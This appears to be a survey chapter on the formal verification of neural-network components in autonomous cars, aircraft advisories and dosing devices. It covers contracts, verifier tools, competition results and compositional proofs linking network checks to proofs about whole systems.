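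Failure probabilities are harder to combine than proofs because components may not fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two redundant detectors. If each fails at most once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million cases. But if low sun blinds both at the same time, they may fail together as often as once in 1,000 cases.

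Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a car's safety record may stop being valid if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around autonomous cars. This dependence weakens one of the main benefits of contracts. Replacing the car's controller changes where the car drives and therefore which images the camera receives. The estimator's measured error rate may then no longer apply, even though the estimator hasn't changed.

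### Later components trust the network's labels

Most components after a perception network receive symbols such as "bicycle" or "vehicle in the left lane", not pixels. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had done.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s), and labelled her a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then between "other" and "bicycle", but was never "pedestrian". Whenever the label changed, the path-prediction software discarded her earlier positions. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore repeatedly predicted that she would stay out of the car's way, and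 the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. There were other problems as well as the labels. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, the software held back braking for a second after it detected the emergency, and the safety driver was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

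The path predictor worked as designed throughout, so checking it against its own design rules would have found no fault. The fault was that the component receiving the labels treated a new label as a new object. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a wrong model of the world, for example one that omits a pedestrian or treats an uncertain relation as definite. They want engineers to verify each translation into symbols, and components to pass on their uncertainty and report when they cannot determine an answer. The Tempe car already labelled unknown objects "other", which shows that the receiving component must also handle such reports safely.

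A label can also be consistently wrong without affecting any decision in training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If engineers train the network only on whether the car should stop, it can label pedestrians as red lights and still get every decision right. In an example from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), engineers reuse these labels in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, so it could drive at a pedestrian. A proof that the ambulance always stops for anything labelled "pedestrian" would not prevent this, because the label doesn't reliably refer to people.

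### Does a learned component need its own specification?

Because a pedestrian can't be defined precisely, Seshia and colleagues suggested that engineers specify the behaviour of the whole system, or of a subsystem they can describe precisely, and leave the learned component without an exact specification. For example, "Keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state and doesn't mention a network. They thought a "likely specification", inferred from examples of behaviour, could be enough for testing the component itself.

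A compositional proof needs a statement about each part of the system, including the network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* describes finding suitable statements as the main challenge of the method.

However, the statement about the network does not have to define its task. The 5 m limit that the quotient gave for the braking car's estimator is precise, but it does not describe what an obstacle looks like. Seshia and colleagues are therefore right that engineers can often check a design without an exact specification of perception. This approach helps less when the requirement on the whole system is hard to state, as it would be for a program that must hold a sensible conversation.

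Checking the implementation is harder. The 5 m limit applies to the difference between the network's output and the true distance, and the true distance is not in the image. To prove that the network stays within the limit, engineers need a description of which images the camera can produce at each distance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that realistic sensors are hard to model. Researchers have therefore tried several substitutes for this description.

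Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator. Its settings s include the number and positions of the pedestrians, and it turns them into an image g(s), to which the network f responds with f(g(s)). The specification is then:

For every s, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Here Φ states that the response is right for the pedestrians in s. The team proved a property of this kind for a toy driving network. Such a proof covers every image the simulator can produce, including untested ones, but no other images.

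*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network in place of the missing definition. Engineers train this network to recognise stop signs, and can then check that the driving network brakes whenever the stop-sign network detects one. The check still passes if both networks miss a faded sign.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* recommends partial specifications, for example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that shifting the image by one pixel must not change the answer. These rules can expose some errors, but a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies both. The paper also suggests a simpler requirement for avoiding collisions, which is to detect whether there is an object at all. According to the paper, engineers may be able to specify this completely and implement it in conventional code. But the car then can't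 give pedestrians more room than other objects, even though their movements are harder to predict.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract bounds what the network can output in each true state, but only for part of the environment. All these substitutes provide the statement a compositional proof needs, but how far the proof applies to a real road depends on how well the simulator, the second network or the chosen part of the environment matches that road.

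### What better tools could change

Some of the five causes are limits of present tools. Contract languages can be extended to probabilities, as Vin and colleagues have begun to do. Tools could also check how labels pass between components, including what happens when a label changes or is uncertain. The lack of meaningful parts inside a network is partly a design choice. Engineers can divide a large network into several smaller ones with agreed outputs between them, although this may reduce performance somewhat, and each smaller network remains opaque.

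Better tools would not remove the other limits. No proof can show that a formal definition matches what people mean by "pedestrian", because what people mean is not formal. Russell and colleagues make the same point about specifications in general. A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible can fully meet its specification by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A person has to recognize that the goal should have been a clean floor.

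A proof also cannot show that the real world contains only what the environment model permits, or that future images will resemble those in the tests. Proofs about conventional components have these limits too, but their assumptions are often few and easy to check. For example, an engineer can measure the input voltages of a logic circuit. The conditions under which a neural network that processes camera images works are much harder to list. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend looking for assumptions that the system can monitor while it is running, even if these are stricter than the proof requires.

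## What can neural-network verifiers prove, alone and in a control loop?

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is the standard example of a learned system whose inputs have known meanings. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. An engineer can write a contract for such a network, such as requiring that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

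A neural-network verifier can check this contract. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, it tries to determine whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X. X is the contract's assumption and Y is its guarantee. X usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one. The verifier proves that this holds for all of X, finds an input in X whose output is outside Y, or stops without an answer.

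The usual query for image networks is local robustness, where X contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small ε, and Y contains the outputs that give the correct label.

### Bounds and splitting

Most of these networks are built from ReLU neurons. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Consider a tiny network with two such neurons:

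y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. How large can y be?

One way to answer this is bound propagation, which passes bounds through the network layer by layer. In its simplest form, the bounds are intervals. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high, because interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent, although the two differences can't both be positive.

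Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. Since y = 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 1. Interval bounds alone cannot prove y ≤ 1.5, but one split is enough to prove it.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1, since the inputs cancel. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z). Using the same slope for both neurons gives the exact lower bound, y ≥ 0, but slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1.

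Even the best lines leave a gap between the bound and the true output. Where x₁ = x₂, for example, the true output is 0, but the upper line still allows 1. These gaps carry over into later layers, so large networks usually need both good bounds and splitting. Splitting on k neurons whose inputs can have either sign produces up to 2ᵏ cases. A verifier avoids most of them by dropping a case as soon as its bounds prove the property, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

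### α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV3

α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds like these on a graphics processor (GPU). The α part adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible. The β part feeds the conditions from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, back into the bounds. The tool handles many types of network, including transformers.

Marabou comes from the SMT tradition. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), such tools encode the network and the property as mostly linear constraints. A solver then searches these constraints, splitting the problem into cases where the network is nonlinear. Vehicle, a language for specifying networks, sends its queries to Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the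 best performers in the field's annual competition. Marabou was not among the ranked tools in 2025 or 2026.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a MATLAB tool that tracks sets of values instead of bounds. Its basic object is the star set, which contains every point c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where c is the centre, the v's are directions and the coefficients a satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In the tiny network, the inputs form a star with centre (0.5, 0.5), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by weights and adding constants changes only the centre and the directions. At a ReLU, the exact method cuts the star in two, here by adding a₁ ≥ a₂ to one half and a₁ ≤ a₂ to the other. The approximate method keeps a single, larger star.

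Under a time limit, an exact method can settle fewer queries than an approximate one. On 20 ACAS Xu queries about one property, with a limit of 900 seconds each, the exact method settled 11 and ran out of time on the other 9. The approximate method settled 13 and left 7 undecided, taking 0.7 seconds on average.

NNV3 also checks properties that most verifiers do not, such as whether a network still works after its weights change slightly. This matters when engineers round the weights to fit a network onto a small chip. Tumlin and colleagues proved for 69 out of 100 test images that an error in one layer equivalent to 8-bit rounding would not change the classification, compared with 13 images using an earlier method. NNV3 can't yet handle attention, the mechanism at the centre of language models.

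For networks too large for proof, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on sampled inputs and builds a set that should contain nearly all outputs. In a test on a small object detector, 9,230 samples per property gave at least 99.9% confidence that a new input from the same distribution would have at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in the set. This guarantee is weaker than the one the braking proof assumed, because it depends on the input distribution and the set may miss some outputs.

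### What the verifiers solved in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs the tools on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 16 benchmarks in the main track, with α,β-CROWN in first place. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 24 benchmarks and another win for α,β-CROWN. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

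The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a wrong answer. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advisories | 13,000 | Advisory is acceptable in a given range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
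| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | Estimate is close to the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
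| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its queries let only a single pixel change. The transformer queries let every pixel change by 1/255 of the brightness range, and attention is harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers also removed the queries that simple bounds could prove. Because the 94% was measured on a deliberately chosen set of problems, it is weak evidence of the share of an engineer's own queries that a tool would solve.

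Splitting accounts for much of α,β-CROWN's success. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool, uses the same kind of linear bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, although part of that gap may be because it ran without a GPU.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. When its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about them, only 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifiers trained to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel labelled only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and about 35% of the images were both labelled correctly and proved robust.

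The image generator is the entry in the table most like the braking car's estimator. One network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form a network with only five inputs, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. As with the simulator approach of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, the check covers only pictures the generator can produce. The queries also cover only small ranges of distances and scenes.

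A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, and one from α,β-CROWN. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require proofs that another program can check. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. Because the designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof.

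Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. An input very close to the boundary can therefore violate the property in one implementation of the network but satisfy it in another.

### From one decision to a control loop

These queries concern a single use of a network, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR-Express analyse the network together with equations for the physical system it controls.

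An adaptive cruise control from the ARCH-COMP competition shows how they work. The car travels at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind another car, which suddenly starts to slow down. Every 0.1 s, a network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses the acceleration. The car must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel, which is 52 m at 30 m/s, for the next 5 s. The analysis proceeds in rounds:

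1. Begin with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can give for these states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the cars can reach in the next 0.1 s under any of those outputs.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state. Then return to step 2 with the states possible at the end of the 0.1 s.

After 50 rounds, the analysis covers 5 s. The exact sets soon become very complicated, so the tools enclose them in simpler, larger ones. If the larger sets are safe, so is the system. If they aren't, the system may still be safe, and the tool has to try again with tighter sets or look for a real violation.

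The enclosures can grow even when the real system settles down. Suppose a cart starts within 1 m of a target, and at each step its controller moves it by u = −x/2, where x is its position relative to the target. The cart halves its distance at every step, so after ten steps it is within 1 mm of the target. In interval analysis, if x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new position x + u appears to be between −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 m after ten. The cause is the same as in the ReLU example: the analysis treats x and u as independent, although x determines u.

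The tools therefore use sets that preserve such connections. JuliaReach represents the network's inputs and outputs with zonotopes, which are stars in which each coefficient has its own fixed range. For the physics it uses Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that bounds the remaining error. For the cart, a Taylor model would give the position after ten steps as the starting position divided by 1,024, which would remove the false growth. POLAR-Express uses Taylor models for both the network and the physics. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients can also be multiplied together.

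Real networks and physics rarely fit a polynomial exactly, so each round adds a new error. The next round must treat this error as independent of the state, and the system's motion may enlarge it. If errors grew by 10% per round, a first-round error would be about 117 times as large after 50 rounds and almost 14,000 times as large after 100. Larger sets also make the network's bounds looser, so errors grow faster. Daggitt and colleagues report that these tools usually give guarantees only for a bounded time, and that their performance falls rapidly as systems become more complex or time horizons longer.

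### What the closed-loop tools solved in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest competition results for neural controllers. CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax took part. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models. POLAR-Express did not take part, though its forerunner POLAR entered the 2022 competition (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2022).

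The 12 benchmarks include pendulums, aircraft, a drone and a docking spacecraft. Their controllers are much smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP. The controllers whose size Sasaki and colleagues report have between 60 and 512 hidden neurons, and no system has more than 12 state variables. Eleven of the benchmarks last 10 to 50 control steps. The other, CartPole, lasts 500 steps, because a cart balances a pole for 10 s and the controller acts every 0.02 s.

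CORA verified 14 of the 23 benchmark instances it attempted, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. It took about 3 seconds to verify the cruise control and 33 seconds to verify the drone, which has to reach a target height and stay there.

The spacecraft was one of two undecided cases. It has four state variables and a controller with two layers of 256 neurons, and for 40 steps it must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated flights appeared stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", as in the cart example. The other was a double pendulum, over just 20 steps.

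CORA verified CartPole only after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of the original. Proofs over hundreds of steps are therefore possible, but this one covered only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the benchmark's starting states.

Splitting helps here too, because a smaller starting set produces smaller enclosures. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller because it had to split the starting set repeatedly. Verifying a controller of the same size whose training accounted for uncertainty took 2.3 seconds. The result can therefore depend as much on how engineers trained the network as on the tool.

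Tools are hard to compare because they don't always analyse the same system. immrax models the controller as acting continuously, whereas in most of the benchmarks it acts at intervals. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER, that solves two of the largest problems, an airplane and the attitude control of a rigid body. CORA is inconclusive on both in the same tests. But these tests replace continuous motion with discrete steps, so a proof doesn't rule out a violation between steps or an error in the approximation.

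A bounded horizon is a serious limit for most real systems. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead is still travelling at more than 20 m/s when the guarantee ends, and the proof does not cover the next second. Running the analysis for longer extends the guarantee, but it still ends at a finite time.

Proving a property of a single step is sometimes enough to cover all future time. In the cart example, every position within 1 m of the target leads to one within 0.5 m, so by induction the cart never leaves the original range. Abadi and Lamport used the same kind of induction for contracts. A neural-network verifier can sometimes check such a step directly if engineers build the physics into the network. VNN-COMP included 12 queries about safety conditions of this kind, and α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. But someone first has to find a set that the system never leaves, and the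 systems in these queries had at most six state variables.

### What the results contribute to a compositional proof

A neural-network verifier determines whether one component meets its contract, and the result can be used like any other implementation check. After retraining the network, engineers only need to rerun the same query.

However, the verifier doesn't determine which contract the rest of the system needs. Local robustness is the most common property in the competition, but it would not complete the braking proof, which needs a bound on the error in metres. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the system's requirements. The verifier also doesn't show that the assumption holds. A proof that a controller behaves well for every speed up to 30 m/s doesn't cover a car travelling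 at 35 m/s, and whether the car reaches that speed depends on the engine, the road and the controller's earlier decisions.

Closed-loop tools answer that last question by calculating which states actually occur. But this verification is monolithic. The tools treat the network and the physics as one block, so a change to either means repeating the whole analysis. The result covers only one loop, one set of starting states and one time horizon, so a supplier could not use it as a contract for building a replacement part.

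The ARCH-COMP benchmarks also leave out perception. The cruise-control network receives the true distance to the car ahead, which a real car would have to estimate. An engineer could add the estimator's contract by widening the network's input set in step 2, for example by 5 m in each direction. The closed-loop analysis would then rely on the contract without examining the estimator. But every round would add this uncertainty again, so the enclosures would grow faster and the analysis might fail sooner.

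## How can a proof about a network be joined to a proof about the whole system?

Neural-network verifiers don't show that a contract makes the whole system safe, and closed-loop tools usually cover only a few seconds. Daggitt and colleagues avoid both limits by splitting the proof in two. They write a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is the physical world. Given a requirement Φ on the whole system, engineers look for a network contract ψ that lets them prove two statements:

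ψ(N)

For every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural-network verifier proves ψ(N), the statement that the network N meets its contract. The other statement is that the system is safe with any component that meets the contract. This second statement doesn't involve the network's weights, so engineers can prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs written by people or by AI. These provers support induction, so the result can cover all future time.

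### The crosswind car

The main worked example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore set for a conventional controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 m wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, and a controller changes the car's sideways velocity. The car must stay on the road as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 m.

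Let p be the car's position relative to the centre line, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the sensor reading. A prime marks the value one step later. The model is:

w′ = w + d′, where the change in the wind d′ is between −1 and 1

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is between −0.25 and 0.25

v′ = v + c, where c is the controller's output for the readings s′ and s

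The controller is a neural network, and its contract is that |c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever s′ and s are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

The expression 2s′ − s equals s′ + (s′ − s), which is the car's next position if it moves sideways as far as it did in the last step. The network's output c must cancel this predicted position to within 1.25 m. For example, readings of 1 m and then 1.5 m give a predicted position of 2 m, so c must be between −3.25 and −0.75.

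To see why this keeps the car on the road, consider the position one step further on:

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + (v + c) + (w′ + d″)

The previous step gives v + w′ = p′ − p, so this becomes p″ = 2p′ − p + c + d″. The velocity and the wind speed have dropped out, which is useful because the car measures neither. Replacing each position with its reading minus the sensor error gives:

p″ = (c + 2s′ − s) + d″ − 2e′ + e

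The contract keeps the absolute value of the bracket below 1.25. The change in the wind adds at most 1, and the two sensor errors add at most 0.5 and 0.25. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 m from the centre line, so it is still on the road. The next reading is off by at most 0.25 m, so it is within 3.25 m of zero. This means the contract's assumption holds again, and the same argument applies at every later step. If the car starts on the centre line in still air with no sideways velocity, the first step moves it by at most 1 m, so the first two readings are also within range.

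The proof covers a wind that strengthens forever, because only the wind's change per step is limited. This is partly an artefact of the model, which lets the car build up any sideways velocity it needs. The example is also much easier than a real control problem. The formula c = s − 2s′ meets the contract exactly, so the car doesn't need a neural network.

### One specification in three forms

A team needs the specification ψ for training the network, for the verifier and for the theorem prover. The tools for these three tasks use different languages, so teams usually write ψ three times and judge informally whether the versions agree.

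Units make this harder. Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the car's software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network. A reading between −3.25 and 3.25 m becomes a number between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the output, the verifier must look for a case where y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. Such a case would violate the same contract, now written in a form that a road engineer would not recognise. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the lack of a practical way to link the two versions the "embedding gap". In 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* described their Vehicle language as the only attempt to support this link in a programming language.

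In Vehicle, engineers write the contract once, in metres, together with the rescaling formula. Vehicle then compiles it into three forms.

For training, it produces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the contract. Under one of the available translations, if c + 2s′ − s is 1.5 for some pair of readings, the loss for that pair is 0.25, the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.25. Standard training methods then adjust the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the network more likely to meet the contract but does not guarantee that it will.

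For verification, Vehicle produces queries for Marabou in the network's own units. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

The file produced for the theorem prover declares the network as a function with unknown contents and states that this function meets the contract. Engineers import the file and use the statement in their proof about the whole system.

Vehicle can check only what Marabou can, so the contract's constraints must be linear. Vehicle's language can already express nonlinear contracts, but the verifiers that handle them do not yet support the file format Vehicle needs, so Daggitt and colleagues left the ARCH-COMP benchmarks out of their 2026 work. Vehicle also needs a contract that somebody can write down, which excludes most vision and language tasks.

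The 2024 version of Vehicle supported only one theorem prover, Agda. The 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial prover that banks use. The team proved the crosswind car safe for all time in each of the four. Connecting a prover took an average of 775 lines of code in that prover's language, but Isabelle took only 178 because it already had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input. Each prover also needed fewer than 1,000 lines inside Vehicle, compared with about 64,000 for the training and verification parts. Engineers can therefore choose a prover for its mathematical libraries without rebuilding everything else.

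### A drug-dosing device

The second case study needed such a library. It concerns a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

A standard model gives the concentration at time t after a single dose D:

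C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. Under the network's contract, the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit.

The proof assumes that doses are spaced so that each passes its peak before the next. After a new dose, the contribution from earlier doses can therefore only fall, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. Their sum therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the contract applies again. Induction extends this to any number of doses.

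The generated file uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, the peak is about 0.0415 times the dose. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore output a dose of up to about 240. Marabou cannot work with the exponentials in the formula, so Vehicle uses rounded bounds on them, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to train a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou to verify it. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for all time.

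The result is still far from a usable medical device. The model treats the body as a single container of blood, and the team trained the network on simulated data. The contract covers only certain patients, such as those aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kg. It also rules out only overdoses, so a network that gave almost none of the drug would satisfy it.

Even here, the two halves of the proof do not match exactly. Marabou's limited handling of strict inequalities forced the team to adapt the contract. In the generated Rocq file, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the dose only has to be positive and below 0.001. Such a dose raises the concentration by up to about 0.00004 at its peak, so this condition alone would let a patient who is exactly at the limit go over it by that amount. The difference has no medical importance, but a formal proof must still account for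 it, and engineers cannot assume that every adaptation will be this harmless.

### What the provers take on trust

None of the four provers checks that the network meets its contract. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ(N) is an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. In Isabelle, it is an explicit assumption of the final theorem. In Agda, a short piece of code calls Vehicle to check whether the verification succeeded. The final result therefore depends on Marabou and Vehicle being correct, as well as the prover. If a bug in Marabou causes it to accept a network that violates the contract, the car may leave the road even though every step in the theorem prover is correct.

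Daggitt and colleagues accept this because the alternative does not scale. According to their 2024 paper, the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. They reduce the risk from Vehicle itself by proving in Agda that the training loss and the verifier queries agree with the specification. For the translation into prover code, the 2026 paper gives only a written argument, which assumes that the main parts of the compiler work correctly. Verifiers that produce checkable proofs could eventually replace the axiom.

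Another risk is that someone retrains the network and forgets to verify it again. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. In Agda and Rocq, the proof fails if the hash no longer matches. Vehicle doesn't yet have this check for Isabelle or Imandra.

### Deriving the contract from a control envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the same split but obtain ψ differently. They work with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Engineers use it to verify a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state, rather than a single controller. Once the envelope is verified, any controller that follows it is safe.

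Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car that must stay at a positive position p. Its controller picks a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. At p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, for example, the car may reverse at any speed below 20 m/s. KeYmaera X proves by induction that p then stays positive forever. A method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the controller's inputs and outputs, which gives the network's contract:

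p > 0 ⇒ p + Tv > 0

For realistic systems, this formula is rarely linear. In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, a car closing on another at speed v and able to brake at rate B needs a gap of at least v²/(2B), the same stopping-distance formula as in the braking example. Most neural-network verifiers cannot handle the v² term. The team therefore built NCubeV, which encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the problem into linear queries for an existing verifier.

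The straight lines are only approximate, so a counterexample may be false. Each counterexample lies in a region where every ReLU in the network stays in the same state, so the network is linear there. NCubeV can therefore use an SMT solver to test the exact formula in that region, with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. It can also list every region that contains a real violation.

On cruise-control networks, NCubeV took 47 to 300 seconds to prove safety or list all the violations. A harder test used networks with 270 ReLU neurons that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It had eight cases, depending on the previous advice. With the other aircraft in level flight, NCubeV proved two cases safe in about 20 minutes each. It found the other six unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 counterexample regions per case, and most of these six took four to five and a half hours.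 In one counterexample, the network advises a climbing pilot to descend, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

For one of the two safe cases, the approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and the proof succeeded only because of the exact check. Neither proof covers the advice "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, a less complete search found counterexamples for these two cases as well.

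Compared with the published Vehicle case studies, this approach handles nonlinear contracts and derives ψ automatically once the envelope exists. But Daggitt and colleagues (2026), who include Teuber, point out that a pen-and-paper argument connects the NCubeV result to the KeYmaera X proof, so no program checks that the two fit together. Vehicle generates the input for both the verifier and the prover from one specification, although the prover still accepts the verifier's answer without checking it.

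### Splitting the task instead of the system

Another way to avoid one long closed-loop analysis is to divide the task into stages. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated model racing car that has to avoid the walls of a track. The tracks are built from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind of segment is a mode with its own controller. A further set of networks, the mode predictor, determines which controller to use from the readings of the car's laser distance sensor.

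Every mode has an entry region and an exit region, which specify the car's position, direction and speed. The proof has two parts:

1. From anywhere in a mode's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
2. The exit region of every mode lies inside the entry region of every mode that can follow it.

In the contract for each track segment, the assumption is that the car starts in the entry region, and the guarantee is that it finishes in the exit region. Straights can have any length above a minimum, so the proof for them uses induction to show that the car keeps returning to a small set of positions and directions near the middle of the road. Together, the contracts guarantee that the car can complete any sequence of segments, including tracks that nobody has tested.

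The mode predictor sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a sharp turn can look like a straight from far away. The team therefore verified the complete controller in each segment, including cases where the predictor chooses the wrong network.

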